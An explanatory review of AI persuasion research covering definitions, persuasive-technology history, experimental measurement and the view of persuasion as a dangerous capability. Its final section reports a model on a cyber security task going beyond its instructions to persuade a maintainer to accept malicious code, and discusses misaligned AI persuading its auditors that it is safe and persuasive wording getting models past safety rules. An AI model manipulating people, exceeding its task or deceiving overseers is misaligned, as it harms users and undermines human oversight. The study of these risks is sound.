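# AI systems as persuaders: definitions, strategies and concerns about influence

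## What counts as persuasion by an AI system

*Persuasion in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Dehnert and Mongeau, 2022) defines AI-based persuasion as a process in which an AI system generates, augments or modifies a message designed to shape, reinforce or change its recipients' responses. Most of the systems that researchers now study under this heading are large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to write replies to questions or instructions. ChatGPT, released some months after the definition appeared, runs on such a model. Experimenters have since tested language models as persuaders in politics, marketing, public health and charitable giving, and *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) surveys the early results.

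Dehnert and Mongeau describe persuasion by AI as symbolic, meaning that it works through signs, mostly language. A locked door changes what people do, but it isn't persuasion because it doesn't use signs to influence them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) includes the same requirement and two others from older research on human persuasion, that the influence must be intentional and that it must not be coercive. The AI must also be communicative, meaning that it contributes to what the receiver reads or hears. A program that predicts which households will give to charity and passes the list to a human fundraiser does not meet this requirement.

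Before the definition used the verbs "generate", "augment" and "modify", Hancock, Naaman and Levy had applied them in *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020) to exchanges between people in which a program works on the messages "on behalf of a communicator". Their examples range from spelling correction and Gmail's ready-made replies to whole messages and online profiles. The phrase "shape, reinforce or change" comes from the study of human persuasion. Shaping a response means producing an opinion where the receiver had none. Reinforcing one means making an existing opinion firmer, so a message can persuade people who already agree with it.

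Under this definition, a message designed to convince counts as persuasion even if it convinces nobody. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computational work on persuasion, starts from O'Keefe's stricter definition, in which persuasion is a *successful* intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication, while that person remains free to choose.

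A language model can generate, augment or modify a persuasive message, such as a hospice's appeal for donations. When it generates the appeal, the fundraiser supplies the hospice's name, running costs and target sum, and the model writes the whole letter. When it augments the appeal, she has already drafted a page about one patient's last weeks, and the model adds a paragraph on what £20 pays for. When it modifies the appeal, she has finished the letter and asks for a version for one reader, a retired nurse who donated last winter. The model rewords the opening around night shifts and drops the explanation of palliative care.

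These cases all count as AI-based persuasion, but the AI system's contribution varies widely. When it only rewords a fundraiser's letter, all the reasons to donate are still hers. Comparing the reworded letter with her original measures the effect of the rewording, while comparing an AI-generated letter with no letter measures the effect of the whole appeal. The press could describe either result as "the persuasive power of AI".

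### Thin and thick AI

Dehnert and Mongeau call AI "thin" when it shows few or no signs of a machine, may show signs of a person, and communicates in a limited and indirect way. The nurse's letter is an example, since it has a letterhead and the director's signature but nothing that points to a machine. "Thick" AI is plainly present and converses with the receiver, like a chatbot on the hospice's website that introduces itself as an AI and answers questions about how donations are spent. Rogiers and colleagues describe two experiments with charity chatbots. In one, several coordinated chatbots asked for donations. Their shared tie to an organisation made them more credible, but some of their approaches came across as too insistent. The other used a multi-step dialogue that based its appeals on checkable data and success stories, and it scored better on both persuasiveness and accuracy.

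With thin AI, receivers judge the person who signed the message, and Hancock and colleagues note that senders commonly do not disclose the machine's role. With thick AI, receivers judge the machine, often using the same social habits they use with other people.

The two terms combine properties that do not always occur together. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes Cicero, a Meta program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy and negotiates with the other players by private chat. Cicero came first in an online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Its messages were as direct and interactive as any chatbot's, but they lacked thick AI's open signs of being a machine. A leaflet labelled "written by AI" is openly artificial, but its reader cannot talk to it. In such cases it is clearer to state separately whether the receiver knows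 about the AI and whether the receiver can talk to it.

### Purposes, messages and receivers

Some researchers use much wider definitions. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, define persuasion to include any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Burtell and Woodside do not require the influence to have an aim, and count any case in which an AI system alters its users' beliefs. They do so because a system may change beliefs its designers never meant to change, and it is hard to tell whether the system itself intended this. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced through long conversations with the company's language model LaMDA that it was sentient, which Google did not intend. LaMDA persuaded him under Burtell and Woodside's definition, but it is hard to see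 how the case fits Dehnert and Mongeau's, since no one appears to have designed a message to convince him.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, borrowed the 2022 wording but asked whether an output reaches users in a manner "likely to convince them", regardless of intent. Evaluators can estimate this likelihood by testing, which makes the definition usable in a laboratory. It is also very broad, since it would cover an accurate weather forecast, which supplies relevant facts in a manner likely to change beliefs about tomorrow, and much of what people ask language models for every day.

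Keeping the word "designed" avoids that result but requires saying whose design it is. This is easy for the hospice letter, because the fundraiser has the purpose and the model works on her behalf. It is harder for companion chatbots. Burtell and Woodside cite Xiaoice, a romantic companion that began at Microsoft in Asia. Its makers optimised it for the number of exchanges per session, and it averaged 23, compared with nine for text messages between people. The makers want long conversations, while the user wants company. Burtell and Woodside also imagine a restaurant that pays for such a chatbot to recommend it when a lonely user asks about dinner. At least three parties would then be behind the message.

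The usual definitions of persuasion cannot settle whether a model can itself be one of the parties. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion and deception in language models, points out that definitions in this area often rest on intention and belief, concepts that do not apply straightforwardly to such systems. Experimenters avoid this difficulty by supplying the purpose themselves. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, gave their model a covert goal in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. There is no such certainty about purpose in everyday use. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) audits the persuasive techniques that models use there without being instructed to persuade.

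Some influence carries no message, as when a social network's ranking program puts one post above another. Hancock and colleagues left ranking and recommendation out of their subject because they thought so large a field would make a poor research framework. Burtell and Woodside count recommendation systems as persuaders, and worry that a system tasked with predicting clicks may do better by making its users more predictable. They also say that nobody knows whether this happens in practice, and the evidence they cite is a simulation with artificial users. El-Sayed and colleagues include recommenders only in combination with AI that generates content. Yet their six mechanisms of persuasion, as *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) lists them, include altering the choice environment, which need not involve any argument or text.

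Suppose a language model builds the hospice's donation page and includes a box for a monthly gift that is already ticked. The 2022 definition, applied strictly, excludes the box, even if it raises more money than the letter. The narrow definition is practical because it allows studies of messages to be compared with one another, but it does not justify treating a result about messages as a measure of everything AI does to opinion.

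Restricting the definition to human receivers also excludes a growing class of cases, in which the receiver is an AI system. Bozdag and colleagues treat AI as persuader, target and judge of persuasion, and they report that persuasive wording can get language models to set aside their safety rules. The definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers shifts in "human or model opinions". The hospice's letter, for example, might well reach an AI assistant that sorts the nurse's post before the nurse sees it. Results from one kind of receiver need not hold for the other, because models may not respond to influence as people do.

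### Coercion, nudging, deception and manipulation

Coercion uses force or threats to leave the receiver no acceptable alternative. Nudging changes how choices are arranged, as a pre-ticked box does, but the receiver can still choose otherwise. Deception deliberately causes a false belief, as a hospice would if it invented the patient in its fundraising letter. Manipulation bypasses or degrades the receiver's capacity to reason, for instance by working on a widow's guilt until she donates to relieve it. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and reasons that the receiver can examine and reject.

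Researchers disagree about what counts as persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues note that some writers include force and threats, while others include only rational persuasion. They take a middle position, defining persuasion as influence that a person could in principle resist. This definition covers both rational persuasion and manipulation, with deception as a special case of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues use the same classification. In work of this kind, saying that an AI "persuaded" someone does not imply that it did so fairly or unfairly.

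Real conversations are harder to classify than definitions are, because a single conversation can mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion contentious in practice, since researchers disagree about how to identify harmful persuasion.

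### Two routes to a changed attitude

Dehnert and Mongeau draw on the heuristic-systematic model, a psychological theory Chaiken proposed in 1980. In this model, people process a message in two ways. In systematic processing, they work through the arguments and judge their merits. In heuristic processing, they rely on a quick cue, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of other people who agree. Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, from 1986, makes much the same distinction between a central route for careful thought and a peripheral route for cues.

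Motivation and ability determine which route a person mostly uses. A donor whose mother died in the hospice, and who has a free evening and some knowledge of accounts, may read the figures closely. Someone who opens the same letter on a crowded bus may notice a familiar name among the patrons and give £10. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) gives an example from social media. Followers who know that an influencer was paid for a recommendation tend to question it, while those who don't know may go by the influencer's looks or popularity.

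An AI persuader complicates the theory, because the AI can itself be a cue and different people read it differently. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, observe that the same output may strike one user as expert knowledge and another as a corporate script. In transcripts of conversations with DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories, they found that some participants dismissed its arguments because they thought it naive. One told it that it took whatever was written down as the truth. Facts and figures are ambiguous too, because a reader can check them or take their quantity as a sign that the writer knows the subject. A shift in opinion looks the same in both cases.

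The distinction between the careful and quick routes does not match the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. Trusting a cardiologist about the heart, for example, is a sensible use of a cue. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation partly by its use of such shortcuts, but they also mention Gigerenzer's view that under uncertainty intuition and experience often lead to better decisions than long analysis. Hölbling and colleagues add that the two-route models do not explain how a change in attitude becomes an intention or an act. Many people who think well of hospices, for example, never give to one.

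### How experiments measure persuasion

The outcome an experimenter chooses to measure therefore matters. Hölbling and colleagues distinguish attitudes, intentions and actual behaviour. Asking people how persuasive they find a message is easier than measuring these outcomes, but it may overstate the message's real effect.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the attitudes of 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with statements about a randomly assigned political issue. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to talk with a language model instructed to argue for a set position or to join a control group that had no persuasive conversation. After the conversations, which lasted two to ten turns, both groups rated the same statements again. The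 persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything, including stubbornness, except the conversation. The control group accounts for the fact that people often answer the same question differently the second time, even if no one has argued with them. In some experiments the control group also chats with an AI, but about an unrelated subject, so that the chat is equally novel for both groups. Dropouts can make the groups less alike. Between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants left after assignment and before the final rating. The team repeated the analysis using each of these participants' first answers in place of the missing rating, and the main results held.

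Effects on such a scale are measured in percentage points. An effect of six points means that the average final rating was six points higher with the conversation than without it, not that six people in a hundred changed sides. Everyone might have moved six points, or one person in ten might have moved sixty and the rest not at all.

Not every experimenter uses a scale of 0 to 100. The seven studies that Hölbling and colleagues pooled included five-point scales, a 101-point scale and, in one case, the plain share of people who went along with the persuader. To put such results on a common footing, statisticians divide the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average:

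*d* = (average in the treatment group − average in the control group) ÷ standard deviation

This quantity is Cohen's *d*. Hölbling and colleagues report Hedges' *g*, which is the same figure with a small correction for studies with few participants.

Suppose the hospice tests its chatbot on 1,000 people and asks them how willing they are to support it, from 0 to 100. The group that talked to the chatbot averages 56 afterwards and the control group averages 50, with a standard deviation of 25. The effect is 6 percentage points, or 6 ÷ 25 = 0.24 standard deviations. With this many people, the correction in Hedges' *g* changes the result by less than 0.1%. If the answers had varied less, with a standard deviation of 12, the same 6 points would have been 0.5 standard deviations. Readers therefore need the standard deviation to convert either measure into the other.

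Researchers often report an odds ratio for outcomes with two possible values, such as donating or not donating. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 30 per cent of the chatbot group and 20 per cent of the control group donate, the odds are 30 ÷ 70, or about 0.43, for the chatbot group and 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25, for the control group. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.7. Reading this as "70 per cent more donors" overstates the result, because the share of donors is ten percentage points, or 50 per cent, higher in the chatbot group.

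Akbulut and colleagues used odds ratios throughout their experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Some outcomes were actions, such as signing a petition or donating part of a bonus (£3 in Britain) in the public policy experiments. Participants didn't know that the researchers had invented the campaigning organisation that would receive the donation. Other outcomes were ratings from 0 to 100 that the researchers converted to yes or no. A participant who began on the opposite side from the model counted as a "flip" if their rating crossed the midpoint of 50, so a move from 49 to 51 counted but a move from 5 to 45 did not.

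The size of an effect also depends on what the control group received. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs information cards that leaned towards one side, as the model did. An odds ratio of 1 in their results means that the model did no better than the cards, which may have been quite persuasive themselves. Hölbling and colleagues compared language models with human persuaders and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations. This near-zero figure means that models and people were about equally persuasive, not that the models had no effect. None of these units shows how people were persuaded. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy" because both fair and manipulative arguments may have contributed to it.

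Wardle and colleagues object to studying persuasion through randomised trials. They accept that trials can establish cause and effect, but argue that the trials reduce persuasion to a short-term shift in attitude, when it unfolds over time and includes later behaviour and habits of looking for information. They add that a conversation with a language model is not one fixed treatment, since every reply from the participant changes what the model writes next. A finding by Hackenburg and colleagues partly answers the objection about time. When they questioned participants again after a month, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained. An average over thousands of varied conversations is still valid, but it hides differences between them. Wardle and colleagues read what the people most invested in a conspiracy theory wrote in the DebunkBot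 transcripts, and found that resistance was central among them.

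## Persuasive technology: the view that computers can help people change willingly

Persuasive technology is interactive technology designed to change attitudes or behaviour without coercion. The field took shape at Stanford University in the 1990s around products such as exercise monitors, educational games and a computerised baby doll for teenagers, none of which could compose an argument. Its designers started from the fact that people often want to change but fail to. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa (2009), in *Persuasive Systems Design*, note that users of health software often have the information they need and even the right attitudes but struggle to act on them. Such people may welcome a persuader, much as they might hire a personal trainer. The psychologist B. J. Fogg set up the Stanford Persuasive Tech Lab in 1997, and the lab called him an optimist about technology's power to help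 people succeed at "what they already want to do".

### Are people polite to computers?

A trainer's praise works because the client cares what the trainer thinks. A program's praise can work the same way only if people respond to the program somewhat as they would to a person. Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford set out to show that they do, starting with politeness. Reeves and Nass (1996) observe that if a book's writers phone a reader to ask how she liked it, she will probably say it was fine, but she may be less kind if someone else calls. In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass and colleagues (1999) tested whether people extend the same courtesy to a computer that asks about itself.

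In the politeness experiment, which the group first published in 1994, each student worked through a lesson on a desktop computer. The computer presented 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date, and the student indicated how much she already knew about each. It then gave her a 12-question test and told her, as it told every student, that she had got eight right. It also praised its own teaching, so that a favourable rating would be the polite response. To keep the computer impersonal, the researchers gave it no voice or picture and never had it call itself "I". The student then rated the lesson and the marking on a list of adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly". Some students did this on the computer that had taught them, some on an identical computer in another room, and some on paper.

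Students who stayed at the same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who moved to the other one. The answers of those who stayed also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. Each group had only ten students, all regular computer users. People in these experiments denied having been polite to a machine. To explain the result, Reeves and Nass argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living creatures behaved socially, so people respond to social cues automatically, whatever their age or experience.

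If that explanation is right, another thirty years of living with computers should make no difference. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, leaving out the paper questionnaire. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the name that Nass and his colleagues gave their theory.) The average score was 5.7 in both groups, and the answers varied about equally. Heyselaar concedes that participants may have assumed the two computers shared their data, and so been polite on both. The sample was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, so the study could have missed a small one. But it found nothing like the large difference in the original experiment.

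Heyselaar suggests that people treat machines socially only while the machines are new to them. Five of the earlier studies cited found this social response to other technologies, and four did not. Heyselaar sorts them by novelty, counting a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016 as new, but a text chatbot in 2003 as familiar. This sorting is not very convincing, because few people in 2003 had much experience of chatbots. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* gives the idea better support. In that study, adults aged 18 to 29 showed no social response to computers, while those aged 43 to 51 still did.

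Other experimenters had challenged the theory much earlier by changing what people believed about their partner. Shechtman and Horowitz had participants type to a computer that gave scripted replies, and told some of them they were talking to a person in the next room. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people deferred more to an interviewer, and tried harder to engage or appease it, when it was labelled human rather than a computer. This suggests that people care more about what another person thinks, even if they are also polite to machines.

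### Captology

Nass's group found other social responses besides politeness. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of on-screen characters in health programmes, reports, for example, that people preferred computers that flattered them and cooperated more with a computer assigned to their own colour team. Fogg came to Stanford as a doctoral student during this work. In 1993 he named his own subject "captology", from "computers as persuasive technology", according to MIT Technology Review (2010).

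Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, defined persuasion much as Dehnert and Mongeau later did, and required an intention to persuade. A rainstorm, for example, makes people buy umbrellas but does not persuade them to. In Fogg's view machines have no intentions either, so the intention must come from people. It may come from the designer, as in a video game made to teach children healthy habits. It may come from someone who passes the product on, like a mother who gives her son a pocket organiser hoping he will become tidier. Or it may come from the user, like someone who buys a calorie counter to change how she eats. Designers can most easily argue that they help people change willingly in the case of the calorie counter, because its user is both persuader and receiver. The argument is harder to make for the organiser, because the son may have been happy as he was.

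Fogg also distinguished three ways a computer can persuade. As a tool, it makes an action easier or supplies information for a decision. As a medium, it provides an experience, such as a simulation of cause and effect. As a social actor, it offers support or disapproval, or invokes social rules. He illustrated all three with an imaginary office recycling bin. The bin weighs the paper and calculates how many trees the staff have saved (a tool), shows a picture of a tree that grows as they add more paper (a medium), and thanks each person aloud (a social actor). Only the spoken thanks depend on a response like the one Nass studied, so much of captology could hold despite Heyselaar's result.

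Fogg's 2003 book, *Persuasive Technology*, lists six advantages of computers over human persuaders. Computers are persistent, allow anonymity, handle huge volumes of data, can present information in many forms, scale easily and can be almost everywhere. A program can remind a smoker of her plan every morning for a year, and she can tell it about a relapse that she would hide from her doctor. The same program can help a million other smokers.

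None of these advantages requires a computer to argue better than a person. In Affective Design's *An Interview with Dr. BJ Fogg*, Fogg said that until 2003 he had expected the best human persuaders always to beat the best computers. He then came to think that computers could win in certain contexts, and pointed to websites that track which tactics work on each visitor to build what he called persuasion profiles. In 1998, he had warned researchers that if a program persuades better than a pamphlet, the result holds only for that program and that pamphlet, not for computers and print in general. By that reasoning, his later claim about computers and people is also hard to test in general. The same caution applies to comparisons of language models with human persuaders, such as those Hölbling and colleagues pooled.

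### Motivation, ability and prompt

In 2009 Fogg proposed a model in which a person performs a behaviour only when three things coincide: enough motivation, the ability to do it, and a trigger, which he later called a prompt. Smashing Magazine's *Combining UX Design And Psychology To Change User Behaviour* (2016) gives the example of a prompt reminding a user to go cycling. She owns a bicycle and knows how to ride it, so her ability is high, but if it is pouring with rain and she has little motivation to go out, the prompt will fail.

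A designer can use the model to identify whether motivation, ability or a prompt is missing. A patient who wants to take her blood-pressure tablets and can easily do so, but keeps forgetting, may need only a prompt, such as the GlowCap, a pill-bottle lid that flashes orange when a dose is due. The lid will do little for a patient who lacks motivation because the tablets make her dizzy, or for one who lacks ability because she has run out and cannot get to a pharmacy. The designer does not need to argue any of these patients into a different opinion of the medicine.

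Smashing Magazine adds that supplying all three may still not be enough, because people differ. Paying people to exercise may motivate some and discourage others. In a 1973 experiment, Lepper and colleagues promised some preschool children an award for drawing with felt markers, which they already enjoyed. A week later, with no award on offer, these children showed half as much interest in the markers as at the start. The model is also hard to refute unless researchers measure motivation separately, since any failure to act can count as proof that the person was not motivated enough.

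### Persuasive Systems Design

Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa thought Fogg's framework useful for understanding persuasive technology but too limited for building it, because it did not explain how to turn its principles into software requirements. Their Persuasive Systems Design model covers only software that persuades "without using coercion or deception". They ask designers first to work out who intends what, in what situation people will use the system, and whether the message should rely on careful thought or quick cues. Designers then choose from 28 principles in four groups of seven.

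Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa applied the model to Nike+, a running system that combined a sensor in the shoe with a music player or wristband and a website. The first group of principles, primary task support, makes the running itself easier to manage. A beginner who wants to run five kilometres can follow a ready-made training programme instead of planning her own, and Nike+ records her pace, distance and calories. The second group, dialogue support, covers the feedback she gets from the system, such as a reward and a message of congratulation when she reaches a target.

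The third group is credibility support, which gives users reasons to trust the system. Nike+ presents its programmes as the work of elite trainers and uses the word "coach". The last group, social support, involves other people. The beginner can join a team that has to cover 500 miles in a season, compare her times with other runners' and compete for public recognition. A team goal also puts her under pressure to run her share.

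The model also includes ethical conditions. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa hold that persuasion should always be open and that users should know the overall goal at every step. They left out two of Fogg's methods, surveillance and conditioning (using rewards or punishments to train a behaviour), because people often cannot choose whether to be observed and because conditioning is often not open.

Some of the strategies they kept are less gentle than the definition suggests. To illustrate the use of social norms, they describe an application that shows smokers newborn babies with serious health problems caused by their mothers' smoking. A pregnant woman who has tried and failed to stop may feel mainly guilt when she sees them. The ban on coercion and deception does not rule this out, because the pictures may be accurate and nobody forces her to look.

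### Whether the systems worked

Nike+ shows that designers can build the principles into a product, but not that the product makes people run. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa described their article as conceptual and asked for experiments. Reviews of particular uses have been fairly encouraging. Fischer reviewed more than twenty studies in 2008 and found that telling households how much electricity they used typically cut their use by 5 to 12 per cent. Cugelman, Thelwall and Dawes reviewed online health programmes in 2011 and found that the most effective ones resembled health coaching, in which people set goals, learn about the consequences of their behaviour and track their progress.

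However, the evidence has serious weaknesses. In their 2014 review of persuasive technologies, Hamari, Koivisto and Pakkanen found that the evidence rarely came from randomised controlled trials. Many trials relied on volunteers. People who sign up to test a cycling app may already cycle more than most, or be about to start, and without a control group a researcher may credit the app with a change that would have happened anyway. In 2021, Cellina and colleagues checked for such self-selection in a trial of a travel app and found no sign of it, but few researchers run this check.

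Self-reports are also unreliable, because users forget what they did or report what they wish they had done. In a study of household energy use, Wemyss and colleagues found that people who had returned to their old habits still believed they had kept up the new ones. Fogg had recommended judging persuasive technology by behaviour partly because researchers can measure it without asking people to report on themselves, but many trials relied on questionnaires.

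In short trials, the effect of novelty can also look like persuasion. Heyselaar describes studies in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the benefit shrank after three weeks. In another study, people who chatted for three weeks with a chatbot meant to be a friend liked it less with each conversation. This problem matters most in health, where the aim is often a lifelong habit. MIT Technology Review reported a claim that electronic pill-bottle caps raised the share of patients who follow their treatment from 50 per cent to between 80 and 90 per cent. To judge such a figure, a doctor would need to know how long the improvement lasted and how many similar patients with ordinary bottles followed their treatment.

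Even when a system works, researchers often cannot tell which part of it caused the effect. Nike+ combines planning, praise, expert backing and team pressure, and a trial of the whole system would not separate their effects. *Behind the software*, a study of weight loss over six months with a mobile health system, examined features from the Persuasive Systems Design model because it was still unclear what made such systems effective.

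### Rules for designers, and the user's consent

Fogg's early advice on ethics was to list who gains and who loses from a technology. When a computerised slot machine uses animation and narration to make gambling more compelling, its manufacturer and the casino benefit, while players lose time and money. He asked designers to avoid deception, respect privacy and enhance personal freedom, but thought values varied too much for one set of rules to suit every case.

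Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander tried to write such rules in 1999. Pacific Standard's *The Invisible, Manipulative Power of Persuasive Technology* calls their work one of the first examinations of the field's ethics. The two argued that a machine cannot bear responsibility, so if a slot machine leads someone to gamble away her savings, the blame falls on its makers, on those who bought and installed it, and on the gambler, who still made a choice.

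"Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology" proposes eight principles. Designers should not pursue an outcome, or act from a motive, that would be wrong if a person were doing the persuading, and they are responsible for every reasonably predictable result. They should respect users' privacy as much as their own, and scrutinize especially closely any product that passes personal information to someone else. They should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless disclosure would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal. Their products must not misinform. The last principle, called the golden rule, is that designers should never try to persuade anyone of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves.

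The ban on misinforming applies even to well-meant lies. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander imagine bathroom scales that tell a teenage girl she weighs less than she does, to reduce her risk of an eating disorder. They reject the idea, partly because a girl who discovers the trick may stop trusting all such devices. The duty to foresee results applies to the doll that simulates a baby to discourage teenage pregnancy. The doll might cry all night before an important exam, or a girl might enjoy looking after it and want a real baby. The designers should plan for both, perhaps with an emergency off switch or a teacher's supervision.

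The golden rule tests the designer's consent instead of the user's. A designer who loves running may be glad of three reminders a day to exercise, but a user recovering from an eating disorder might not agree to them. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander partly anticipate this problem. They use an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, asking designers to choose rules as if they did not know whether they would be the persuader or the person persuaded. This should make the rules fairer, but the agreement is still imaginary, because nobody has asked the actual user. Their exception to disclosure adds to the problem by letting the persuader decide when the user need not know.

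A user may also agree to a goal without agreeing to the methods. The Nike+ beginner wants to run five kilometres, but she may not want team-mates to depend on her mileage. Tikka, Tiitinen and colleagues (2025) try to build such wishes into the design by choosing persuasive features with the help of self-determination theory, the psychological theory that people need autonomy, competence and good relationships with others. This is a better safeguard than the designer's good intentions, provided the company wants users to be able to say no.

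Many companies had priorities other than helping people change willingly. MIT Technology Review's *Technology and Persuasion* describes how GSN gave its games away and earned money from advertisements and virtual items. The longer it persuaded people to play, the more it could earn, and it used data on players to refine its tactics. Its players chose to play, but presumably very few set out to play for longer. Fogg told 032c, in *Meet DR. BJ FOGG*, that he had worried a lot about persuasive technology in the 1990s and early 2000s, and that its innovations had come from companies such as Facebook rather than academic laboratories.

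### Systems that compose their own arguments

Most of the designers' case also applies to language models when a person asks for help. Someone who tells a chatbot that she wants to stop smoking is in the same position as the buyer of the calorie counter. The chatbot can act as a tool by calculating what she would save, as a medium by describing her first week without cigarettes, and as a social actor by encouraging her. Fogg's worries apply too. He warned in 2003 that novelty can hide a technology's persuasive intent, that persuaders can exploit the good reputation of computers, and that a computer can affect a user's emotions without being affected in return.

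It is less certain that people will treat a language model as a social partner. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that they will, because chatbots are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. Robots also give rich cues, but in the experiments in *One size fits all?* (2026), people were less considerate towards robots than they are towards other people, even after the researchers adapted the task. A language model may be able to persuade people without this social response, since it can also give reasons.

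The defence that people are willing to change does not apply to most experiments on persuasion by language models. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, for example, had not asked for help changing their political views. Evidence that a step counter helps willing people walk more cannot show how much a model's arguments will change the views of people who did not ask to be persuaded, or justify trying to persuade them.

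The ethical rules also depend on designers knowing what their product will tell people. Someone at Nike approved the congratulatory message before any runner saw it, and could have disclosed, tested or removed it. A language model writes each reply during the conversation, so its makers can disclose their general methods but not the particular arguments a user will meet. They may also learn that a chatbot has misinformed someone only when they read the conversation afterwards, whereas someone who programs scales to understate a girl's weight knows in advance that they will misinform her.

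## The view that persuasive skill is a dangerous capability

The designers of persuasive technology worried mainly about whether users had consented. Other writers worry about a system's skill at changing the minds of people who never asked for its help. AI researchers call an ability, such as hacking, a dangerous capability if it could do serious harm in the wrong hands. Those who count persuasion as a dangerous capability think a system that could reliably change minds would give whoever directs it, and possibly the system itself, power over voters, customers and officials.

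### How the argument runs

Many decisions depend on which side persuades more people. A campaign can win a close election by shifting opinion, and charities receive donations when their appeals persuade donors. Burtell and Woodside put worldwide advertising spending in 2021 at over $700 billion, about 0.75 per cent of world output.

It is easier to buy airtime than skilled conversation. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, an early statement of the argument, Barnes (2021) thought that friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than existing campaigns do. No campaign can give every voter a persuasive friend, but a language model could make skilled conversation widely available. Burtell and Woodside note that a model does not tire, can draft several replies and send the one most likely to work, and can ask a patient about her exercise as often as is useful, while her doctor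 may see her only every few months. Its conversations can also take place privately on voters' phones, so a candidate cannot see and answer them as they could an opponent's television advertisement.

Power could then move to those with the best system. Burtell and Woodside expect this to favour people with money, personal data and AI expertise, or states and criminals if the law stops companies from using the technology. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that equal access would not solve the problem. If two rival candidates rent the same model, its maker can still give one an advantage by deciding which positions the model will argue for.

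A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might persuade the people who audit it that it is safe. Burtell and Woodside also warn that if machines became more persuasive than 99 per cent of humans, people's beliefs might come to depend on the few who run the machines, or on whatever the machines had an incentive to promote.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has done much of the work of measuring this capability. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), the institute's Anna Gausen divides influence into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking, and treats it as contributing to other risks, including loss of control over AI. The institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) covers two years of studies with over 80,000 participants. It also describes an incident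 from the summer of 2026 in which a model working on a cyber security challenge went beyond its instructions and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AI systems therefore sometimes try to persuade human gatekeepers, although a single case cannot show how often they would succeed.

### An early forecast

Barnes, who drew heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, was far from certain that the danger was real. She described three possible persuaders precisely enough to give each a probability. After talking to someone who knew it might lie and fake evidence, a "highly competent" persuader would have an even chance of becoming the source that person trusted most for the next few days. A companion would, after some months, affect its user's opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would. An assistant would earn its user's trust by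 being right about everyday matters the user could check, and the user would then rely on it for matters they couldn't check.

She estimated a 15 per cent chance that the highly competent persuader would become feasible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and a 30 per cent chance each for the companion and the assistant. She called these numbers "very made-up".

One reason to expect progress was that developers can easily measure success by asking people what they think after a chat. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute practice conversations. But Barnes argued that people are hard to persuade. Humans evolved among others who wanted to manipulate them, so natural selection should have left few easy ways to do it. Only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and political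 canvassing seemed to have small effects at best.

The worst outcome she described is a slow one, in which ideologies use persuasive AI to keep their members and recruit others until isolated groups can no longer cooperate or correct their mistakes. But she thought the threat was perhaps a tenth as large as the more familiar danger of misaligned AI.

Some heads of AI companies have been less guarded. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said in 2023 that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that super-persuasive machines would overwhelm many people, perhaps including himself.

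### From parity to advantage

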